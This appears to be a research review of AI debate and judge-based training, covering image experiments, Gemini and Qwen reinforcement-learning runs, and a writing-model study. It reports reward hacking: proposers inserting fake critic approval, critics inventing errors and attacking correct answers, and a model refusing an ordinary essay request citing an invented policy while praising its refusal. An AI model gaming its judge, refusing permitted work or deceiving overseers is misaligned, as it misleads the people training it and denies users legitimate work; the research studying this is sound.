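The researchers varied how hard the agents optimise by using quantilizers, which Taylor proposed in 2016. A quantilizer ranks its options and picks at random from the top part of the list. Picking from the top tenth, like best-of-10, can make an option at most ten times as likely as it would be under a random choice, which limits how much harm a bad option can do.

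There are 58,905 possible sets of four cells to reveal. For each class, a quantilized consultant ranks these sets by the judge's confidence in that class and averages the confidence over the top k. It commits to the class with the highest average and shows the judge one of that class's top k sets. The strongest consultant has k = 1 and looks only for the most convincing set. The weakest averages over all 58,905 sets, which amounts to combining thousands of the judge's answers.

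With the judge frozen after learning from random cells, the results for selection accuracy were as follows.

| Images | Weakest consultant | Strongest consultant | Strongest debaters, two turns | Classifier that sees the whole image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 93.5% | 90.4% | 95.3% | 99.2% |
| MNIST, whitened | 94.7% | 72.0% | 93.0% | 99.7% |
| FashionMNIST | 79.4% | 72.6% | 79.5% | 90.5% |
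| FashionMNIST, whitened | 72.5% | 50.6% | 73.3% | 97.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 49.1% | 40.9% | 47.8% | 70.9% |
| CIFAR-10, whitened | 44.4% | 31.5% | 40.3% | 69.6% |

Consultancy lost between 3.1 and 22.8 points as the agent became stronger. Debate stayed close to the weakest consultant and beat it by at most 2.9 points, even at the level of optimisation that suited debate best. The judge had learned from random cells, so a strong consultant could search for rare combinations that made a wrong class look certain. In debate, the opponent's cells usually stopped these combinations from working.

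Judge accuracy would have given a misleading picture of consultancy. On five of the six sets, it rose over most of the range as the consultant became stronger, because the consultant chose more informative cells, and it fell only near the end. Over the same range, the consultant's answers got worse. In debate, a stronger opponent had the reverse effect. The agent committed to the true class slightly more often, but the cells were harder for the judge to read.

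### Training the judge on the protocol

The complexity argument for debate assumes a judge with limited computing power but no exploitable biases. A frozen judge that has only seen random cells doesn't fit that description, so the researchers also trained judges on the games themselves. At each step, the agents searched for their best moves against the current judge, and the judge then learned from the true class. The judge in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* had similar training, on reading questions with known answers.

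When the judge could see which class the agent had committed to, debate was about as good as consultancy, or worse.

| Protocol | MNIST | FashionMNIST, whitened |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 94.4% | 75.5% |
| Debate, two turns | 93.4% to 94.1% | 75.4% to 76.2% |
| Debate, four turns | 88.3% to 88.9% | 65.5% to 67.5% |

The figures are selection accuracies, and the ranges cover three ways of scoring the opponent. The researchers had no clear explanation for the poor results with four turns. The agents considered only six candidate cells per turn in those games, so they searched a very small share of the possible debates.

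The trained judges learned mostly to accept the agent's claim, but they penalized false claims often enough to make the true class the agent's best choice. Hiding which player had revealed each cell barely changed accuracy, so these judges gained little from knowing that an opponent was involved. That information did help on MNIST when the judge could not see the claim, raising accuracy in two-turn debates from 87.0% to 92.3% under one scoring rule, but consultancy was still more accurate, at 95.8%.

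The scoring rule can remove a player's incentive to reveal anything useful. Under one rule, the opponent also had to name a class and could choose the same one as the agent. Its reward depended on the difference between the judge's scores for the two classes, so when both players named the same class, every choice of cells earned the same reward. Judge accuracy on MNIST fell to about 58%, even though the agent still usually committed to the right digit. The researchers suggest letting the opponent name its class only after all the cells are visible.

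When the judge was trained only to say whether the agent's claim was correct, selection accuracy fell to about 10%, or chance, in ten of thirteen runs, while the judge's training loss kept improving. This can happen if the judge calls every claim wrong, which leaves the agent no reason to make a correct one. The judge is then accurate even though the agent is useless. Training a yes-or-no judge in a proposer and critic game carries the same risk.

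### Is the opponent only a brake?

The researchers conclude that in these experiments the opponent acted as a regularizer, limiting optimization so that the agent avoided cells that fool the judge. They saw no sign of the advantage predicted by the complexity argument. Their results support this for the images they tested. Debate led the strongest consultant by between 4.8 and 22.9 points with a frozen judge, but the lead largely disappeared once the judge had learned not to be fooled. There was room for improvement, since the most helpful four cells would have let even the frozen judge almost match a classifier that sees the whole image.

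Results with language models are similar. An early write-up from the NYU Alignment Research Group reported that judges were more accurate when debaters were more skilled, but that accuracy rose in the same way in baselines without debate's distinctive features. The follow-up analysis of the Sonnet debates found that averaging over critiques mattered much more than choosing the harshest one.

The images are a poor test of the complexity argument, though. That argument concerns long chains of reasoning that a judge can't complete alone, and here the judge lacked information rather than reasoning ability. The debaters couldn't explain anything, and the opponent used up half of the four cells. The researchers tried letting the debaters attach a one-bit message to each cell, but the agent mostly used the bits to repeat its claim, and accuracy did not improve. They expect debate to help more on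 tasks where the judge lacks computing power, and they don't rule out that larger judges could make better use of the opponent.

A check on optimisation would still be useful for training. In the frozen-judge experiments, the weakest consultant did almost as well as the best debaters, but only someone with the true labels could have known to stop optimising there. Debate kept its accuracy without anyone choosing a stopping point. The weakest consultant also did well only because random cells usually favour the true class. The researchers point out that if the question were about a book, a few random lines would tell the judge almost nothing.

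## Reinforcement learning on the judge's verdict

Unlike sampling and search, reinforcement learning can show whether a trick that fools the judge on one problem carries over to others. In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues published training runs on competition mathematics. They used a weaker judge's verdicts as the reward and the correct answers only for measurement. They trained the model with and without a critic, and describe their results as the first evidence that training by debate reduces reward hacking.

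### One model in both roles

A single model plays both the proposer and the critic. The prompt assigns its role, and each role gets about half the training attempts in each batch. In both roles, the model reasons privately before it writes.

The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stays frozen throughout training and solves 66.7% of the held-out problems on its own. The model in training, from the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash class, starts slightly below that score and soon exceeds it. The researchers chose this pairing because they expect developers to use one generation of models to supervise the training of the next.

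The judge has to decide whether the proposer's final answer is correct, whatever the quality of the reasoning. This is harder than the judge's job in the theory of debate, where a critic only has to lead the judge to one false step. Here a solution with a false step may still end in the right number, so the judge may have to work out the answer for itself.

The proposer's reward, r, is its share of the judge's eight votes, and the critic's reward is 1 − r. A player that breaks the format for private reasoning gets −1 instead of its reward. Critiques are limited to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and a critic that exceeds the limit loses reward in proportion to the excess.

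A debate has several turns but only one verdict, so the training method needs a way to credit individual turns. The program picks one turn at random. If that turn is the critique, the program samples several critiques of the same solution and submits each resulting debate to the judge. Training then makes the critiques that won more votes more likely. Because all the critiques respond to the same solution, the differences in reward come mostly from the critiques themselves.

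### Accuracy with and without a critic

Without a critic, the proposer's reward kept rising during training. Its accuracy rose for a while, peaked and then declined, and the judge's verdicts matched the truth less and less. Kenton and colleagues measured that match with the Matthews correlation coefficient,

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)),

where TP and FP are the numbers of correct and wrong answers that the judge accepts, and TN and FN are the numbers of wrong and correct answers that it rejects.

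Suppose the proposer gets 75 of 100 problems right, and the judge accepts 70 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones. The average reward is 0.80 and the MCC is 0.58. If the proposer then becomes more convincing without getting better at mathematics, the judge might accept 74 right answers and 23 wrong ones. The reward rises to 0.97, and the MCC falls to 0.17.

With a critic, the MCC held steady for much longer, and accuracy levelled off instead of falling. The peak was also slightly higher.

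| Reward comes from | Runs | Peak accuracy on held-out problems | Lower end of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge, with no critic | 3 | 72.6% | 71.7% |
| The judge, after a debate | 4 | 74.7% | 73.7% |
| The answer key (RLVR) | 1 | 77.3% | 75.9% |

Kenton and colleagues summarise this by saying that debate recovered about 45% of the performance gap. Out of 1,000 problems, the model trained without a critic would solve 726 at its best, the model trained with debate would solve 747, and the model trained on the answer key would solve 773. Debate therefore gains 21 of the 47 problems separating the other two models, or about 45%.

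That percentage is less certain than the accuracies behind it, because it depends on a single run with the answer key. If the true peak for RLVR were at the lower end of its interval, debate would have closed about two thirds of the gap. The researchers put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.9%, but they warn that this is overconfident because the calculation treats every attempt as independent, although the model attempted the same problems several times.

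The researchers also used the answer key to find the peak in each of the three runs. A developer without a key would see only the rising reward and could easily train past the peak. Stopping early can limit the damage. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), a developer's report on a model trained against a judge that compares pairs of responses, describes using the version from step 20 to limit drift, although another version scored higher with the judge. Kenton and colleagues consider debate's plateau more useful than its two extra points, because it makes the stopping point less important.

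Some of that stability may come from slower training. To keep the two players stable, the researchers cut the learning rate by three quarters, and they trained the proposer on only half the attempts. The lone proposer therefore got much more training per step, and more opportunity to find the judge's weaknesses. Training a lone proposer at the reduced pace would show how much this matters.

Slow learning probably doesn't explain everything, because slow learners would have kept improving and the debaters seem to have stopped. Kenton and colleagues matched proposers and critics from slightly different points in the same run. Up to about 40% of the way through, later proposers beat a given critic more often than earlier ones did. Critics improved against a given proposer for only about the first quarter of the run. The researchers say they can't explain in detail why debate keeps the judge's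 verdicts stable, or why accuracy levels off below the result for RLVR.

### Habits that win approval without a critic

The lone proposer learned to add approving comments to its own solutions, written as if by the judge or the critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. It also adopted an authoritative tone, relied on mathematical shortcuts and sometimes declared that a problem was flawed.

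In one problem, a boss puts letters 1 to 9 on top of a pile in order during the day, and a secretary types whichever letter is on top when there is time. At lunch the secretary mentions having typed letter 8. The task is to find how many orders are possible for the afternoon's typing. The proposer reasoned that any of letters 1 to 7 might still be in the pile and that letter 9 would come first after lunch, which gives 2⁷, or 128. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it may arrive after the afternoon's typing has begun. The correct total is 704.

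This run had no critic, but after its answer the proposer added a review by "Bob", the critic's name in the prompt, that included the line "Bob can't find flaws." The judge restated the argument step by step and accepted the answer. Its restatement put letter 9 last, where the solution had put it first, and the judge missed the difference.

The judge's parameters did not change during these runs, but its written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The proposer's new style apparently made the judge check less.

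These habits may spread easily because they don't depend on the problem. An approving comment that sways the judge on a counting problem will probably sway it on a geometry problem too, while a method for counting won't help with geometry. Kenton and colleagues found some support for this explanation when they trained on only a fifth of the problems. With the answer key as the reward, the model did much better on the training problems than on new ones. The gap was smaller when the judge provided the reward, so the skill of pleasing the judge carried over to new problems better than the mathematics did. If these habits do spread easily, a few exploitable problems in a large training set could have an outsized effect.

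Two attempts to fix the judge without adding a critic failed. In one, the judge compared two solutions and chose the better one, on the theory that a correct solution would make a wrong one easier to spot. The proposer learned to exploit this judge even faster, because the judge chose for reasons other than correctness. In the other, the proposer had to write short numbered steps that the judge could check one at a time. Accuracy peaked lower and fell sooner, and the researchers suspect that the format took effort away from the mathematics.

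### Why the critic needed a word limit

In the debate runs, the proposer did not pick up the same habits, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed. The critic learned two main strategies. It pointed out steps that the proposer had skipped or not justified, which often convinced the judge. It also quibbled about the wording of the problem, such as whether the numbers had to be real, which won a few votes but rarely a majority.

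The critic could expose an error in a few sentences. One problem was to find the smallest possible value of an expression in three positive numbers. The proposer found a lower limit for one quantity in the problem, assumed that the numbers could reach it, and got an answer of about 15.86, when the true minimum is about 15.97. In fewer than 100 words, the critic pointed out that no three positive numbers reach that limit. The judge worked through the algebra, agreed, and rejected the solution.

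On another problem, the proposer's solution was correct, but the critic claimed that it contradicted itself. The judge checked the algebra and rejected the claim.

The reward for winning overrode the critic's instructions. One prompt told the critic to be an "honest broker" and confirm a correct solution. Another told it to give the strongest evidence against the solution and never suggest that it was correct. The critic often conceded early in training, but by the end it rarely did, and it behaved the same way under both prompts.

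In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic wrote much longer critiques, and the judge, which tends to favour long arguments, sided with it on almost every problem. In their blog post, Kenton and colleagues say that accuracy collapsed in these runs, probably because a judge that rejects nearly everything gives the proposer little incentive to give correct answers.

Limits of up to 150 words kept the game balanced, although at 150 words the critic used more bold text and forceful language and occasionally dominated. The proposer's accuracy stayed stable. Word limits protect the judge from verbosity, but they can also cut off a useful explanation, since a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain.

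The researchers expect players trained by debate to exploit the judge unless something restricts them. They suspect that speaking second gives the critic an advantage, because it can adapt its attack to the solution, while the proposer has to write a solution that will survive any attack. They compare the ideal critic to a defence lawyer who argues as hard as possible whether or not the client is guilty. The critics in their runs fell short of this, writing in capitals and telling the judge that it had to find against the proposer because of some "irrefutable" flaw.

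### Weaker judges and players told to mislead

Kenton and colleagues tested how much debate depends on the judge by weakening the judge. They switched off its private reasoning and limited its reply to fewer than fifty words, so that it could hardly solve the problems itself. They then compared a lone proposer, a debate with a critique, and a debate in which the proposer could also answer the critique.

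The MCC held up best in the debate with a rebuttal and worst with the lone proposer, and accuracy followed the same order. The rebuttal restored accuracy almost to the level that critique-only debate reached with the full-strength judge. Preliminary tests with that stronger judge had shown no benefit from a rebuttal, presumably because the judge already performed well enough without one.

The critic's tactics were worse with the weaker judge, which was easily swayed. Most of the time the critic bluffed, inventing quotations from the solution or claiming that the proposer had misread the problem. When its objections were valid, they were almost always about copying mistakes.

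The proposer also used bold text, capitals and accusations in its rebuttals. Yet the judge focused more on the mathematics when it saw both sides, and the proposer's original solutions were better. The researchers tentatively count this in favour of longer debates, though they had hoped for better behaviour from both players.

To test whether the reward could overcome bad instructions, they also told the proposer to write a convincing solution with a wrong final answer. At first it obeyed, sometimes clumsily. One solution contained the words "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". As training went on, the proposer stopped following the instruction and solved the problems correctly, and its accuracy peaked at about the same level as in training without the instruction.

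The recovery also happened with a lone proposer, so it isn't specific to debate. A correct answer is easier to defend to a judge that can do some of the mathematics. Debate still reached higher peak accuracy than the lone proposer, and its judge was more robust.

With the weakened judge, the researchers also told the critic to lead the judge to the wrong verdict every time. Throughout training, the critic kept inventing arithmetic errors and the judge kept believing them, so the MCC was lower than in ordinary debate. The proposer's accuracy still peaked at about the same level.

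Kenton and colleagues call the test mild. The effect of a sentence in the prompt is easy to train away because it doesn't come from earlier training. Models that had already been trained into misleading would be harder to correct, and the researchers left those for later work. Their blog post also says that debate gives an accurate signal only if both players are trying to win. Two copies of a model that already shared a hidden aim could cooperate to fool the judge. The researchers hope to start from models that aren't misaligned enough to collude and to use training to keep them that way.

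### Paying a critic for the truth

In all of these runs, the critic earned its reward by defeating the proposer. Kenton and colleagues also tried rewarding the critic according to the answer key, which comes close to asking a model to argue for an answer already known to be correct. They trained only the critic, and the released Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the solutions as a frozen proposer.

In one version, the critic acted as the judge. It said whether each solution was correct, and the answer key determined its reward. It learned to do this reasonably well on new problems, so the model could tell good solutions from bad ones.

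In the other version, the critic argued before the usual frozen judge and was rewarded when the judge reached the correct verdict. It had to support correct solutions and attack wrong ones. The critic improved, but slowly. Evidently, persuading the judge of the correct verdict was harder than recognising it.

The researchers suggest two causes. The judge may form an opinion of the solution and keep it whatever the critic says, or its verdicts may be so noisy that a good argument gets little more reward than a poor one. The design of the reward may add to the difficulty. The critic gets the reward whatever it writes when the judge would have been right anyway, and can't get it when the judge is wrong and can't be persuaded, so it learns only from the cases in between.

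An ordinary critic has an easier task because it always argues for the same side and can use any weakness of the judge. A critic rewarded for the truth can use a weakness only when it leads the judge to the right verdict. This suggests that an answer key is not enough to produce persuasive explanations quickly if the judge never changes. In the prover-verifier games, the verifier also learned from the answer key in every round.

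The comparison is loose because the two critics had different tasks, and the researchers caution against comparing their rewards directly. They also didn't study the critics' transcripts from these runs, so they can't say what kind of argument began to work.

### A critic that learned to attack correct answers

A smaller project at about the same time, run through MATS (a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers), had a more worrying result. The proposer became more accurate, but the critic learned to make the judge reject correct solutions.

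The team trained Qwen3-30B, an open model, on the harder problems from the MATH dataset, with Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. They compared training with a lone proposer, with two forms of debate, and with the answer key. The judge decided after one critique in the shorter form of debate, and the longer form added a reply from the proposer and a second turn for the critic. Accuracy rose in every run. With the Llama judge, final accuracy for both forms of debate was between the results for the lone proposer and the answer key.

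In the longer debate, the critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language, repeating that it was incomplete and was not a proof. Sometimes it agreed with the proposer in its first turn and then denounced the solution in its last, when the proposer could no longer reply. After about 50 training steps, the judge's verdicts became much less accurate, mainly because the judge rejected many correct solutions. With a copy of Qwen3-30B as the judge, the same thing happened more gradually.

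Accuracy could rise while the judge got worse because a − b, the gap between the judge's acceptance rates for right and wrong answers, apparently stayed positive. Suppose the judge accepts 10% of correct solutions and 2% of incorrect ones. It rejects 90% of correct solutions, but a correct solution is still five times as likely to be rewarded as an incorrect one. The training method compares each attempt with the average of the other attempts at the same problem, so a low overall reward does no harm. But the gap is only 0.08, and a slightly more effective critic could easily eliminate it.

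Several differences between the two projects could explain why the judge held up in one and not in the other.

| | Kenton and colleagues | The MATS project |
|---|---|---|
| Model in training | Gemini 2.5 Flash class | Qwen3-30B |
| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B, or a copy of Qwen3-30B |
| Problems | Competition problems with room for improvement | Harder MATH problems, which the model could mostly solve |
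| Length of a critique | 50 to 150 words | Up to 768 tokens |
| Last word | The critic, or the proposer when there was a rebuttal | The critic |

Kenton and colleagues stress that the choice of problems matters. They think the Qwen model had nearly mastered its problems before training began, which led the MATS team to handicap it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. When the Qwen model was also the judge, it could tell right solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly at the start, and the different training methods were hard to tell apart. A critic has little to add then, because most solutions are correct and the judge can already check them, so the critic can win only by attacking correct solutions.

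The MATS team mostly blame the rules of their debate, which reward the critic only when the judge rejects the solution and let it speak last. They suggest penalising the critic when the proposer can show that an objection is spurious, or having both sides give their closing statements simultaneously. They don't know whether these changes would make the debate robust or just move the problem elsewhere.

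Speaking last can't be the whole explanation, because the critic also spoke last in most of the Gemini debates. The length of the critiques may matter more. When the Gemini critics had no word limit, they also won almost every debate, so the main difference between the two projects may be that the Gemini critics usually had one.

The MATS results come from one random seed and about 100 training steps, at roughly $250 per run. The team also say they spent more effort on the prompts for debate than on those for the lone proposer. Their finding that debate raises accuracy is therefore weaker evidence than the transcripts of the critics' behaviour, where anyone can see how the judge fails.

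### Whether the critic has to learn

Training two players takes a lot of compute and is hard to balance. A fixed critic would be simpler, but the evidence conflicts on whether it works as well. Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary runs that frozen critics did no better than no critic, and concluded that the critic has to train alongside the proposer. In best-of-N experiments at Arcadia Alignment, by contrast, adding an ordinary critic raised accuracy, but optimising it added almost nothing. Elasky and colleagues also got their gains with untrained critics, though they trained neither player.

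Part of the disagreement probably comes from how strongly the proposer was optimised, since reinforcement learning gives it far more chances than best-of-20 to find errors that a fixed critic misses.

The critic's willingness to concede may be another factor. The Arcadia prompt forbade the critic to concede, while the Gemini critics often conceded early in training and learned to stop. If the frozen critics in the preliminary runs also conceded often, they would have given the judge little help. In that case, telling the critic in the prompt not to concede might provide some of the benefit of training it.

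Neither explanation has direct support. Kenton and colleagues give no accuracy figures for the frozen critics, and a critic that improves against its opponent doesn't necessarily make that opponent more accurate. The clearest test would compare three versions of the same training: one with a critic that learns, one with a frozen copy of the starting model under the same word limit, and one with a frozen copy that isn't allowed to concede. The MATS team list a frozen critic among the controls they most want to add.

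### Judges of open-ended writing

Mathematics has answer keys, so researchers can see when a judge has failed. For essays and advice, they usually rely on a stronger judge instead. In their blog post, Kenton and colleagues suggest that future debate experiments train against a small judge and measure the results with a more powerful one kept out of training. A study from March 2026 shows how that measurement can go wrong, though it involved no debate.

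Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used gpt-oss-120b as their standard of quality. They had it score, from 0 to 9, about 164,000 responses to a wide range of requests, and trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce the scores. Some of these judges reasoned before giving a score and others did not. The researchers then used each judge to train three small language models for up to 1,200 steps, and had gpt-oss-120b score the trained models' responses.

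Every model trained with a judge that didn't reason ended up severely reward hacking. The training judge's scores climbed towards 9 while the scores from gpt-oss-120b eventually fell. A larger judge only delayed this. A penalty for moving too far from the starting model also failed to prevent it, as did a scoring guide that gpt-oss-120b wrote for each request.

With judges that reasoned first, scores from both the training judge and gpt-oss-120b kept rising, and the gpt-oss-120b scores jumped after 700 to 1,000 steps. The jump came from responses in which the trained model, Llama 3.1 8B, refused the request and then argued that refusing was correct. When asked for an essay of at least 350 words on habits a person should change to be successful, it refused, saying that platform policy forbade it to write text. It then marked the end of its response, praised the refusal as correct, and quoted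 an invented policy that banned exactly this kind of essay. The researchers found the same strategy in more than 100 responses they checked by hand.

The large judge's prompt included specific warnings about such tricks, and the judge still gave them high scores after the researchers added more warnings. The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, which was not used in the training. On the creative-writing portion of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares pairs of responses, the model beat the benchmark's reference model about 90% of the time and ranked above Gemini 2.5. A developer who didn't read the responses would have taken this for a great success.

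The writing model's self-praise resembles what the lone proposer did in the mathematics runs, where it also wrote the judge's verdict into its own solution. An answer key exposed the proposer's deception, but in the writing runs the researchers were using the judge in place of an answer key, and the model fooled it.

The study also shows that a judge's accuracy on ordinary responses is a poor predictor of its value in training. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with gpt-oss-120b, the largest judge that didn't reason scored 87.8 and the smallest of the main reasoning judges scored 85.9, but the reasoning judge produced higher scores in training. Judges that wrote about 980 tokens before scoring also led to higher scores than those that wrote about 40. But these training scores come from the same large judge that the models learned to deceive.

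A critic might have pointed out that no such policy existed. But nobody has shown that adding a critic would have worked in these conditions, and a critic trained to win could have invented a policy violation in a good essay. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to have much more trouble telling persuasive or flattering arguments from sound reasoning when a task has no objective answer, and they list such tasks as the most important gap in their evidence.

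### Changing the judge

So far the judge has stayed fixed while the other players learned. Another approach is to use debate to improve the judge, or at least its labels. This approach grew out of research on weak-to-strong generalisation, which studies whether a strong model can learn to do a task well from a weak model's imperfect labels.

In *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (2024), one model argued that a proposed answer to a science question from the SciQ dataset was correct, and another argued that it was wrong. After several rounds, a weak model read both final arguments and decided whether the answer was valid. Those decisions served as labels for training a stronger model. The judge's parameters don't need to change, because the arguments only help it label the data.

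In *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2025) went further and trained the weak supervisor itself. According to Kenton and colleagues, Lang's team fine-tuned it on data that the strong debaters had generated. The supervisor can then learn some of what the stronger models know before it labels anything.

This would make the weak model a better supervisor as long as the debaters' arguments are mostly sound. If they aren't, the supervisor may learn the mistakes of the models it is supposed to correct, and a deceptive debater could directly shape its own judge. Kenton and colleagues instead keep the judge frozen and treat it as trusted, so the debaters can exploit its weaknesses but can't add new ones.

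Researchers have also begun to test groups of judges. Averaging eight votes from one model reduces random variation, but it doesn't correct an error that the model makes every time. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026), Voudouris and colleagues have shown that such systematic errors could let a dishonest debater win, and a more varied jury might reduce the risk. The paper describes judge exploitation as an open challenge and compares panels that differ in size, mix of judges and rules for combining votes.

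Using varied judges would help most against tricks that work on only one of them. It might help less against the kind of deception in the writing study, where gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1, which come from different model generations, both rewarded responses that refused the user's request.
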